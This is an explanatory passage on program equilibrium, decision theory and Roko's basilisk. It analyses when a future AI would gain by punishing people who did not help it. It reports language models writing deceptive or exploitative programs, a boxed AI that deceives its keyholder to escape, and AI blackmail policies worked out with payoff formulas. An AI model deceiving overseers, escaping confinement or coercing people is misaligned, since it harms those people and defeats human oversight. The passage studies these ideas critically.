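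Critch extends the result to programs that aren't alike. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. The limit on proof length has to increase with the length of the opponent's code, since longer programs take longer to reason about. Any two fair programs cooperate once both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

The theorem establishes that a high enough limit exists, but finding the proof could still take far too long. A program that tried every possible text would be too slow, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the computations might be intractable. Oesterheld and Filan interpret the proofs as a model of players who have good beliefs about each other, though neither is sure that anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

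Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote out the theory of limited proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. They also settled an open problem about the game between FairBot and the program that cooperates unless it can prove defection. Gödel's theorem doesn't settle it when proofs are limited, because one can confirm that there is no short proof by checking them all. Duclaux and colleagues instead used a transposition argument, which relies on the symmetry between the two programs. FairBot defects exactly if there is no short proof that the other program cooperates, and the other program cooperates exactly if there is no short proof that FairBot defects. If swapping the programs turns a proof that FairBot defects into an equally short proof that the other program cooperates, and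 vice versa, then a system that proves only truths can't contain either proof, because a short proof of one statement would make the other statement false. FairBot therefore defects and the other program cooperates, just as they do when proofs can be of any length.

Critch also uses FairBot to criticise causal decision theory. If two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither move affects the other, so on a causal view either could gain by printing D. But no program can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it. The causal theorist can reply, as Lewis would, that this is a reason to submit FairBot, not for FairBot to cooperate once it is running. Oesterheld thinks that asking which program a person should submit avoids much of the philosophical dispute, and that how this question relates to what a program should do once it is running remains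 unsettled.

### Simulating with a small chance of stopping

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) ends the infinite regress of mutual simulation without using formal logic. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move.

Suppose ε is 10% and two copies of the program, A and B, play each other. Each time either copy runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.10.

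1. A draws 0.52, so it simulates B.
2. The simulated B draws 0.83, so it simulates A.
3. This second A draws 0.07, so it cooperates without simulating anything.
4. The simulated B sees A cooperate, and cooperates.
5. The real A sees B cooperate, and cooperates.

The real B goes through a similar process with its own random numbers and may need more or fewer steps. But every chain ends with a program that cooperates outright, and the others copy that move, so A and B always cooperate.

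Each run has a chance ε = 10% of being the last, so the average number of runs, including the first, is 1/ε = 10. About 12% of chains take more than 20 runs. If ε were 1%, the average would be 100.

Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 10% of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the defector gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Defecting occasionally is also worse than always cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability *q* gets 1.4 + 2.5*q* − 0.9*q*² on average, which is highest when *q* is 1. Full cooperation remains the best reply in this game for any ε up to one-third.

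Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation. The program doesn't examine how its opponent works, so it can handle code too complicated to prove anything about. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that the program also cooperates with FairBot, so players don't have to agree on whether to use proofs or simulations.

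### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Tennenholtz proved that programs like MIRROR can make many outcomes stable besides cooperation. In a program game, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as they could secure when the others try to minimize their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is the payoff from mutual defection. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

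Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the first gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.8. This is stable if the second player's program always defects when the first player submits a different program, because the first would then get at most 1. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about the theorem because players can end up in equilibria that are very bad for them. Having more equilibria also makes it harder for players to arrive at the same one.

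Programs that simulate each other can reach fewer outcomes than programs that compare text. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) first address games of three or more players, in which Oesterheld's program may never finish. If each program stops with probability ε = 10% and otherwise simulates two others, each run starts 1.8 further runs on average, and the number of simulations tends to grow without limit.

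One solution uses a list of random numbers that all the programs can see. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, but removes some numbers from the start of the list it gives them, so they have fewer numbers left before they must stop. Programs that store their results instead of repeating the same simulations finish in a reasonable time on average. They can also look back over several imaginary rounds to identify who defected first and punish that player. With a shared list, they can sustain any outcome in which every player gets strictly more than the minimum.

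Without shared random numbers this is no longer possible, as Cooper and colleagues show with a game about three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. If one defects while the other two cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates each hire one, all three pirates get 9.

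With shared random numbers, the other two pirates foresee the same defections and hire lawyers at the same time. The defector gets 9 instead of 10, so nobody defects. If each program has its own random numbers, however, a pirate can do better than cooperating by defecting three-quarters of the time. Each of the others foresees a defection three-quarters of the time, but in separate simulations, so they both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then gets 10.75 on average. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66.

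Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no programs that rely only on simulation can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. This limit doesn't prevent cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has to coordinate a punishment. It also doesn't matter in larger games if the effects of the players' moves add up, because each player can then punish separately. Exactly which outcomes these programs can reach without shared random numbers is still an open question. Oesterheld expects that programs like FairBot could reach nearly all of them with shared random numbers, but nobody has published a proof.

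### When programs see only part of each other

Oesterheld expects that players will usually not see their opponent's full code and may not want to reveal their own. In research he did with others, programs receive only a score for how similar they are to their opponent. This score resembles the matching probability, except that the program receives it as an input and the program's author decides in advance how it should respond. He says that in some cases the additional equilibria are all good, which is an advantage over full access to the opponent's code.

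Duclaux and colleagues study a more general case, in which each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. This is an ordinary program game if the distribution always identifies the opponent with certainty, and it reduces to the original game if the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, since it then carries no information. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model of evolution in which successful programs become more common. Mutual prediction can therefore support some cooperation even when it is imperfect, provided that the information a program receives depends on which program its opponent is.

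### Language models as players

Large language models can read and write programs, so they can play these games themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict and classify the strategies in other programs. They also had models submit programs against each other, both in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative, while others maximised the model's own payoff or were deceptive. Models that can see each other's code may therefore still try to exploit it. The models also revised their programs over repeated games, so some of the cooperation may have come from the prospect of future rounds, which a one-off game lacks.

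Two copies of the same model could easily meet in practice, as Oesterheld notes. Unlike two copies of MIRROR, they can give different answers, because their prompts may differ and models usually choose their words partly at random. A player might know the other's prompt but be unable to learn much from the model's billions of internal numbers, which is another case of partial access. The experiments on similarity scores mentioned earlier suggest that different models respond differently to such information.

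### What the results assume

All of these results require a program's input to depend on what its opponent actually is. In most of them, the program receives the exact code its opponent will run. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange artificial, and think people's ability to read each other is only slightly analogous to it. Howard's slow program needs less computing power than its opponent, but it still needs the opponent's code, and no human has the code of a future superintelligence.

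The code must also be in a form that the other program can use. MIRROR needs an exact text match. FairBot must be able to prove things about the other program, which Cooper and colleagues note may be difficult or impossible if that program is a large neural network. Oesterheld's program can treat such a network as a black box, but it must be able to run the network, and the network must accept Oesterheld's program as input and eventually give an answer.

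Finally, enough players must want to cooperate, and they must agree on what counts as cooperation. FairBot can't make a program that always defects cooperate, and it cooperates with its copies only because its author designed it to look for proofs of cooperation. Some games, like chicken or the one in which a couple chooses between an evening of boxing and one of ballet, have several outcomes that the players might reasonably aim for. Barasz and colleagues found that programs like FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems and don't determine who should give way.

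## From cooperation to threat: whether the AI has a reason to punish

Hofstadter's players can reason about making the same choice because they have the same two options. A human who has heard of the basilisk decides whether to give money or work to AI research, and the AI decides, perhaps decades later, whether to punish her if she didn't. They have no options in common, so they can't compare both cooperating with both defecting.

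In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) accepts the superrational argument for identical agents who know they are identical. He thinks it fails for other agents, because they can disagree about who should get most of the gains and then have to negotiate.

Armstrong also gives a test for when unlike agents can rely on a link between their decisions. The link must be self-confirming, meaning that two agents who both believe in it make decisions that fit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because players who both believe it cooperate. "We will choose differently" is not, because each player defects, expecting the other to cooperate, and so they choose alike.

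For the basilisk, the link would be that the human helps if and only if the AI punishes people who don't help. Suppose both believe this. The AI prefers the outcome with help, so it adopts a policy of punishing. The human prefers the outcome with neither help nor punishment, so she refuses. These decisions contradict the link, so the basilisk fails the test too.

A weaker connection may remain, because the human forms a view of how the AI will treat people who don't help, and acts on it. If her view would have been different under a different policy, her actions depend on the AI's policy, even if the two minds have nothing else in common. The LessWrong wiki's *Acausal Trade* allows for partners with different goals, even when one lives in the other's future, but adds that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. The human can offer the AI an earlier start,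 but only before it exists.

In a trade, both sides want the other to predict them correctly, because both gain from the deal. The target of a threat has no such interest, because the AI has no reason to threaten a human who can't work out what it would do. She therefore has nothing to gain by improving her model of it.

She also needs no unusual decision theory to give in. If she believes that the AI will punish her for not helping, then helping causes her to escape punishment, which is reason enough for a causal decision theorist. The AI is the one that would have to hold one of the unusual theories behind the basilisk, although *Slate* said in 2014 that the basilisk is no threat to people who reject those theories.

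### The follow-through problem

By the time the AI is running, the human has either helped or not, so punishing her would use resources and gain the AI nothing. This was the usual objection on LessWrong.

Human blackmailers have ways around this problem. They may want a reputation that will frighten the next victim, or they may set up a device that carries out the threat for them. In the mechanical blackmail problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has a program that she can't stop once it is running. The program will publish a secret about her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours.

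An AI could build such a device too, or rewrite its own code so that it had to punish. But it could do this only after it existed, when the human had already decided. Roko wrote that the AI might have "precommitted", but no AI could have done so early enough to affect a donor in 2010.

A causal AI therefore has no reason to punish, except perhaps to frighten people who are still alive. That would be an ordinary threat, which they could learn about by seeing someone punished.

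An evidential AI would not punish either. It already knows when it was built, so punishing can't be evidence that it was built earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evidential agents sometimes do better by avoiding information. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, such an agent would pay for a blindfold. An evidential AI might similarly commit itself to punishing before it reads any donor's records. But the date it was built already reflects everything the donors did, so the AI would have to avoid learning that date too.

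### Timeless and updateless punishers

In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob could supposedly threaten Alice if he followed timeless or updateless decision theory. This is less obvious for a timeless Bob, because he takes what he has observed as given, and he has observed that Alice left no money. A timeless agent refuses to pay after losing the coin bet for the same reason.

Yudkowsky's own account of the theory suggests that Bob could punish Alice anyway. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) explains that a timeless agent recalculates everything that depends on its decision, even when it already knows the outcome. The hitchhiker who has reached the city pays because he thinks the driver would have left him in the desert if he had decided not to. The coin is different because it would have landed the same way whatever the gambler decided. Alice's choice resembles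 the driver's. If she read Bob's code and would have paid a Bob who punishes, he can look at the empty account and think that the money would be there if he were going to punish.

So a timeless agent like Bob could have a reason to punish, but only when he can't tell what Alice would have done, a condition that the story leaves out. His decision is linked to her prediction of him, but she then has to decide what to do with the money. She might have correctly predicted that he would punish and refused anyway. If Bob learns that she would have refused whatever he did, or that she never read his code, he must take her refusal as given, like the coin, and he leaves her alone. If she read him correctly and would have given in, a Bob who punishes refusal would find the money in the account and have nothing to punish. An AI that could reconstruct its donors in detail would usually know what they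 would have done, so it would rarely have a reason to punish.

An updateless Bob can be harsher. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced Dai's theory, describes an agent that doesn't explicitly update its beliefs on what it observes. Learning that Alice was a hopeless case therefore doesn't by itself change Bob's policy. If people can predict only roughly how he treats those who refuse, sparing the hopeless cases might weaken the threat to everyone else.

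An AI would also need a reason to be updateless about events from before it existed. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, claims that causal and evidential agents, given the option, would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. But his earlier post suggests that the basilisk isn't in this class. He imagines a causal agent that can redesign itself at 7 a.m. The agent would adopt the timeless theory for predictions that its new code can influence, and keep reasoning causally about earlier ones, which the change can't affect. People's beliefs about the basilisk are all predictions of the earlier kind. An AI that started out causal would therefore not turn itself into a basilisk. Somebody would have to build the AI with an updateless theory, or it would have to become convinced that such a theory is right.

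### When a policy of punishing pays

If an AI is updateless in this sense, whether it should punish depends on how much extra help the policy produces and how much the punishing sets back its other goals.

Some people will expect punishment if the AI is going to punish, and some will expect it even if the AI isn't. Tracking is the first probability minus the second. Let *h* be the amount by which expecting punishment raises a person's chance of helping. A policy of punishing then raises the chance of help by tracking × *h*. If help is worth *V* to the AI, the policy gains it tracking × *h* × *V* per person on average. The AI must also punish everyone who still doesn't help. If a person fails to help with probability *n*, and each punishment costs *c*, this costs *n* × *c* per person. Punishing pays when

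tracking × *h* × *V* > *n* × *c*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose help is worth 1,000 to the AI and a punishment is worth −1. Expecting punishment makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to help, and 95% of people don't help. The condition becomes tracking × 0.1 × 1,000 > 0.95, so the AI gains from punishing if tracking is above 0.0095, or about 1%.

Tracking of 1% is very poor prediction. For example, 10% of people might expect punishment from an AI that was going to punish, and 9% might expect it from one that wasn't. Almost everyone's belief would be unrelated to whether the AI was going to punish, but the AI would still gain slightly from punishing. The required tracking falls further as help becomes more valuable.

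| Value of help to the AI | Tracking above which punishing pays |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00095% |

Poor prediction alone therefore doesn't defeat Roko's argument when the stakes are large. Even if humans could only ever have a crude idea of a superintelligence, it might still have a reason to punish them.

With zero tracking, the AI has no reason to punish, however large *V* is, because people help just as much whether or not it would punish. In the illustration, the AI would lose 0.95 per person under a policy of punishing and gain nothing. How much tracking humans could achieve depends on what they can find out about such an AI.

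Very small values of tracking are also hard to rely on, because tracking can be negative. For example, people might worry most about the AIs that would leave them alone, because those AIs' designers publish the most about them. If help is worth 1,000,000, the AI has to know that tracking is above one part in 100,000 rather than slightly below zero, because if it is negative, punishing would lose the AI help. An updateless AI would also have to make this estimate without using what it later learned about how people had reacted.

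The AI could use fewer resources on punishment by sparing anyone who, as far as it can tell, would never have helped, or by punishing one refuser in a thousand, chosen at random. If punishing one in a thousand made people just as likely to help, the AI would need only a thousandth of the resources and tracking. But people would have to predict a more complicated policy, and a small chance of punishment would presumably frighten fewer of them.

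### The incentive to bluff

The AI does best if people believe that it will punish them and it then doesn't, because it gets their help without spending resources on punishment. Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2014 Reddit discussion, comparing it to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish player does best by convincing the other that she will cooperate if and only if he does, and then defecting. Two AIs that knew a great deal about each other and badly wanted to cooperate might be able to rule out such a betrayal. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to do the same with a future AI, even if they were trying to set themselves up as a victim.

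In terms of the formula, this objection is about tracking. A bluff works on people who would expect punishment whether or not it was coming, and the more of them there are, the less the AI gains by actually punishing. If someone fears the basilisk because of a frightening article, a bluffing AI gets the full benefit of her fear without punishing her, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat.

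Yudkowsky's objection shows that the human must have some ability to tell a real threat from a bluff, but the illustration shows that a very slight ability could be enough. He may have had a higher standard in mind because he was thinking of an AI that wants to be sure of the human's response, as a player in the prisoner's dilemma might. An AI that maximises its average payoff doesn't need to be sure. Yudkowsky also said there were other obstacles, which he did not disclose in case somebody found a way around them, so nobody else can assess them.

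His remark about effort is harder to answer. A person would have to work hard to understand the AI well enough to recognize its bluffs, and doing so would give it a reason to hurt her. In ordinary trade, by contrast, a buyer has a reason to learn to detect fraud, because she gets better deals if she can.

### What punishment costs a benevolent AI

Roko's AI was supposed to care about people, so it would include the suffering of those it punished in *c*. That would make *c* much larger than the price of the electricity alone.

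Roko could reply that *V* is very large too. If, again only for illustration, one person's help would bring the AI into existence a minute earlier, it would save about 104 lives at 150,000 deaths a day. With *h* and *n* as before, and a punishment that the AI considers as bad as one death, punishing is worthwhile if tracking is above 9%. If the AI considers the punishment as bad as five deaths, tracking has to be above 46%, and if it considers it as bad as twenty, no amount of tracking is enough. But if the help would bring the AI forward by an hour, tracking of about 3% is enough even at twenty deaths.

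Counting the suffering therefore raises the threshold but doesn't rule out punishment, as long as the AI is willing to weigh lives against suffering. The objection is much stronger if the AI's values forbid torturing people for gain, regardless of the total. Yudkowsky considered it obvious that an AI built to follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would never do this, since torture and blackmail go against values that most people share.

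Some later versions of the argument drop the assumption that the AI is benevolent and suppose that it wants to exist because that would help it achieve some arbitrary goal. This removes suffering as a reason not to punish, but it also changes how people are likely to respond. People might have other reasons to help a benevolent AI even if they expect it to punish them, but they have a good reason to stop anybody from building a malevolent one. If the expectation of punishment creates more opposition than help, *h* is negative, and better tracking makes the policy worse for the AI.

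### Refusing to give in

People can also make *h* zero by refusing to respond to threats. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that follows functional decision theory would do this in the mechanical blackmail problem, where the blackmailer is a perfect predictor who sends a letter only if she foresees that the victim will pay. Victims who follow causal or evidential decision theory get the letter because, once they have it, they would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer never sends one to a victim who follows functional decision theory, since that victim would refuse to pay even after getting it.

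Both of the other victims would pay beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. A predictor can even get money out of the evidential agent without making a threat. In a second problem from Soares and Fallenstein, you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor then writes to you, explaining that she sent the letter only because either the rumour is false and you will pay her $1,000, or it is true and you won't. Paying is a sign that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents keep the money, since paying has no effect on the termites.

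Whether the functional agent should refuse depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the functional agent still refuses. Above an error rate of 0.1%, she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but this must be a typo for 0.11%, because at 0.011% a policy of refusing would cost only $110 on average.

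A human's refusal to help the basilisk therefore also protects her only if the AI can predict it. If the AI would punish people like her whether or not they were going to give in, refusing does her no good. The mechanical blackmail problem rules this out by defining the blackmailer as someone who runs the program only when she expects payment. Nothing in Roko's scenario guarantees that the AI would likewise punish only people it expected to give in.

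The following table shows what happens if the human and the AI each choose a policy and predict the other perfectly. The human loses 10 units of utility if she helps and 10,000 if she is punished, so she helps only if she expects to be punished for not helping.

| | The human gives in to threats | The human refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI punishes refusal** | AI +1,000, human −10 | AI −1, human −10,000 |
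| **The AI doesn't punish** | 0 for both | 0 for both |

Two of the four combinations of policies are stable. If the AI punishes and the human gives in, neither gains by changing policy alone. The same is true if the AI doesn't punish and the human refuses. As in the game of chicken, perfect prediction doesn't determine which of the two they end up in.

Yudkowsky believed in 2010 that the second one was obviously right. In his angry reply to Roko, he wrote that there was an equilibrium in which agents accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail. But he admitted that nobody could prove this formally without a more detailed timeless decision theory. The mechanical blackmail problem doesn't prove it, because it assumes that the blackmailer responds to the victim's policy.

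A year before Roko's post, Yudkowsky had listed the missing piece among the open problems of timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a commenter imagines entering an AI in a prisoner's dilemma against timeless AIs that know what kind of AI everyone has entered. Two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each timeless AI has an even chance of meeting your AI or another timeless one. If you enter a causal AI, which always defects, each timeless AI can expect 2.5 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect. They therefore cooperate, and your AI gets 6, whereas a timeless AI would have got 5.

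Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the timeless AIs might all defect whenever somebody enters a causal AI, so that nobody has a reason to enter one. That would be a threat, and the person entering the AI could decide in advance to ignore it. He called this the question of "who acts first" in a timeless negotiation, and he had no answer to it.

Refusal can also remove the AI's reason to punish if enough people refuse together. Suppose the AI treats everyone who doesn't help in the same way. In the original illustration, with tracking at 1%, the policy stops being worthwhile for the AI if about 5% of the people who would have given in refuse instead. With tracking at 10%, about 90% of them would have to refuse. One person hardly changes the total, and she suffers if too few others join her. But the people who have heard of the basilisk are far more like one another than any of them is like the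 AI. If Hofstadter's argument applies anywhere in this story, it applies among them, and it implies that they should refuse.

### Commitment races

If the outcome depends on who acts first, each side has a reason to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could lead very capable agents into disaster. He considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, not about how their present options arose. He calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried about their reputation. When two such agents play chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins because the other then swerves.

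Kokotajlo counts an agent as moving second if it learns of the other's commitment and then adapts to it, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. Roko's human lives before the AI, but if she works out its policy and then decides what to do, the AI has in effect moved first. If she resolves to refuse before she considers what any AI might do, she has moved first, as long as the AI takes her resolution into account.

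The best reply to the objection that humans can ignore the threat is that the AI could try committing to punish refusal without checking whether people would refuse. Kokotajlo thinks agents have a strong incentive to become updateless quickly, since doing so amounts to making many commitments at once. When two agents do this without knowing about each other, they can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely but use different standard formulas for dividing gains fairly. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying.

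Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence may not see this coming, because agents want to think for longer but also want to commit before others do, so they may commit when they are less wise than they will become. He also answers the objection that brutal threats are rare in human society. He replies that an AI could make its commitments binding by altering its code, and that people do make such threats when no authority restrains them. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything.

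A race to commit also requires opponents who can still respond. Kokotajlo's agents hurry because others are learning about them and adjusting to what they learn. The people the basilisk would punish have already made their decisions and will not adjust to anything the AI does now, so it can study them for as long as it likes before choosing a policy. It would have a reason to commit without studying them first only if they had been able to predict, before it existed, whether it would do so. That is harder to predict than whether it would punish at all.

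## Can a human predict what a superintelligent AI would do?

People may be unable to predict even whether the AI would punish anyone. A policy of punishing brings the AI help only if people's expectations depend on that policy, and people have to form those expectations before there is an AI to examine.

### What a victim would have to know

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence has a motive to carry out blackmail only if its target thinks about it in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he did himself. By 2014, he thought nobody knew it.

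He didn't say what a victim would need to know. In 2022 Soares gave a fuller account, using a bargain instead of a threat. An AI that wants only paperclips is locked in a box, and it offers the person with the key half the universe to let it out. She reads as much of its code as she can follow and estimates a 50% chance that it will keep its word. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than she could expect from the next AI, so she opens the box. But a dishonest AI would have looked the same to her, and she would have released that one too. The AI can work this out, so it keeps everything.

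If she opens the box, an honest AI ends up with half the universe and a dishonest one with all of it. Honesty is therefore better for the AI only if she is more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep its word as one that wouldn't. Soares thinks this would require her to understand the AI's mind in depth, with no part left obscure. An AI that could alter its own design might even add parts that only other superintelligences can read, so that it could cooperate with them and still cheat her.

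A person's estimate of whether an AI will punish can be right on average and still give the AI no reason to punish or not. Suppose one in ten of the AIs people might build would punish those who didn't help, and a careful reader therefore puts the chance at 10%. Her estimate would be the same whichever of those AIs was built, so none of them gets more help from her by being one that punishes.

The basilisk requires less discernment than the bargain, because the AI might give up far less than half the universe by punishing somebody. In the earlier illustration, tracking of about 1% was enough.

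### Predicting a stronger mind

A weaker mind can't simulate a stronger one step by step, since it lacks the memory and speed. But people often predict things they can't simulate. Someone who barely knows the rules of Go can predict that the program AlphaGo will beat her, even though she can't predict its next move.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that predicting advanced AI may be impossible, object that this works only if we already know what the system is trying to achieve. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its designers think it has learned to solve mazes, but it may have learned to prefer red ground, and once it gets red paint, it starts painting everything.

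In Roko's basilisk, too, knowing the AI's goal wouldn't be enough to predict whether it would punish anyone. We can predict that AlphaGo will win because all its good moves lead to winning, but predicting punishment is more like predicting its next move. If the AI is very good at getting what it wants, it will get people's help using as few resources as it can, but we can't infer from this whether it would punish anyone to do so.

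Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, limits the prediction of programs without ruling it out altogether. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues made a similar argument about AI safety in 2021, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise. An AI could run some other program and start hurting people if that program ever stops. A method that could tell for every AI whether it was safe could therefore also tell for every program whether it stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

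The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting a particular program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is also no general method for deciding whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They still think the result matters, because a highly intelligent system could probably carry out any computation, and anyone who claims it is safe has to show that its behavior doesn't depend on an unpredictable one. But a laptop can also run any program, and we know what it will do when someone opens the calculator. The theorem would protect people from the basilisk only if the decision to punish depended on a computation that nobody could predict, and the theorem doesn't show that it does.

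Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a second argument, which is about particular systems.

1. No intelligent system can be certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it deliberates, because the result depends on weighing the reasons.
2. If there were a simple method for predicting what the system will decide, the system could use it on itself and skip the deliberation.
3. So there is no such method.

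They accept that an outsider who knew every detail of your brain might predict whether you will choose pasta or ratatouille. The calculation would take far more work than it takes you to decide.

The first premise seems wrong about easy decisions. Someone offered one dollar for her house knows, before she weighs anything, that she will refuse. Whether to punish long-dead donors might be just as easy a question for a superintelligence, whichever way it would answer. The argument does suggest why deep thought is hard to predict by simple means, but it is about certainty, and a threat can work on people who are far from certain.

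### Which AI to think about

Someone who could predict any AI she examined would still have to know which one to examine. In *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), LessWrong user edgecase64 defends the idea of trading with agents one can't contact, and several commenters raise this problem. One suspects that for every such partner you hear about, there are any number of rivals who want you to do something different, and compares this to Pascal's wager, which leaves out all the other gods who might reward or punish belief. Another notes that most examples have two agents who model each other, whereas a real agent would face more candidates than there are atoms in the visible universe, so even a superintelligence couldn't model them all accurately.

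The basilisk is a narrower case, since people on Earth are supposed to build it, perhaps within decades. But even two possible AIs can make it unclear whether to help. Suppose AI A would punish everyone who didn't help it, and AI B, which opposes A, would punish everyone who did. You think there is a 1% chance that A will exist and a 0.8% chance that B will, and the punishments are equally bad. Helping A then lowers your chance of punishment by only 0.2 percentage points instead of 1. If B's chance could just as well be 1.2%, you can't tell whether helping A makes punishment more or less likely.

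Rival threats also weaken the AI's reason to punish. If they make people respond to A's threat only a fifth as much, A needs five times as much tracking before punishing is worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, that means nearly 5% instead of 1%.

The AI's demands already conflict across published versions. In Roko's version, donors could protect themselves by giving more to reduce AI risk. A later LessWrong post describes an AI that has some arbitrary goal and wants only to exist, and suggests that a safety researcher might escape the worst punishment by resigning. Roko's AI would presumably punish that researcher for resigning.

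People who take the basilisk seriously reply that the probabilities are unlikely to cancel exactly. The original version is also the best known, which could make it a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. But what stands out to people who read about thought experiments has very little influence on which AI somebody builds. Another reply is that all the AIs humans might create could act as a group, because each benefits if people are afraid of not building AI. But some of those AIs would have opposite goals, and others would care about everyone's welfare. Making one more likely makes others less likely, so it is hard to see what the group would agree to demand.

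The LessWrong entry *Acausal Trade* suggests that an agent could weight its favours by the probability that each partner exists. A person could try to do the same with threats. She would need probabilities for each AI's existence and for what it wants from her, and a small error could reverse the result. The threats may well not cancel out, but that doesn't help her if she can't tell which of them remains.

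### Reasoning in place of simulation

The main reply to these doubts is that a human doesn't have to simulate the AI, because she can reason about it. *Acausal Trade* lists four ways in which agents without contact might predict each other:

1. They know or guess each other's source code.
2. They know that their minds are built alike, so each one's thinking roughly simulates the other's.
3. They simulate each other, or analyse what the other will do.
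4. They know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal, and that it can use resources to pursue that goal.

Nobody has the code of a future superintelligence or could simulate it. Predicting another mind from its similarity to one's own works best between copies. As edgecase64 notes, a digital mind automatically has a good model of its own copies, so AIs may one day deal with each other in this way even if humans never can. A human is left with analysis, and because she knows so little about the AI, she can start only from the fact that it is a powerful optimiser.

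The entry illustrates this with two goals: T, which mainly requires time, and S, which mainly requires space. An agent with either goal might find itself in a universe that has plenty of what the other goal requires. If a T-agent in a universe with plenty of space runs the program for S, it gives up little of its own goal and advances S a lot. An S-agent can do the same for T in a universe with plenty of time. Under certain assumptions, the program that would serve T best on average, out of all possible programs, is one that trades with S.

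In superrational cooperation, both sides gain from the same arrangement, so they have a definite outcome to reason towards. A threat has more than one stable outcome, as in the game of chicken, and a human can't work out which one the AI expects just from knowing that it is a perfect optimiser.

In the later version, a LessWrong user argues that only a tiny part of the AI's mind matters, because most of what a superintelligence knows has nothing to do with whether it would torture a particular person. The case for punishing fits in a paragraph, and in this user's view a human can follow it as well as the AI can.

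This resembles Hofstadter's example of two pupils who do the same division, except that both pupils can finish the calculation. A human who follows the case for punishing has considered only one argument, which the AI would weigh against everything else it knows. The AI could work through the human's argument in a sealed-off part of its mind, like a program on a virtual machine, and then ignore the result. The same user answers this objection by saying that, under a logical decision theory, the AI can discard the argument only if it is unsound, in which case the human was wrong to accept it. That is true, but it doesn't help the basilisk, because the human has to know whether the argument survives every objection a superintelligence could raise, and she can't learn that from the argument alone.

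Expecting another mind to reason as you do is also risky. Tim Chan, who studies prediction between agents in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), makes this point about language models in a comment on other researchers' work. Some recent models think about superrationality when they play games, which seems to help them at least avoid defecting against identical copies. Chan thinks cooperation between different models takes further abilities, possibly quite advanced ones. Other models may exploit a model that simply expects them to think as it does and cooperate, and he sees some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

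### Punishment, bluff or restraint

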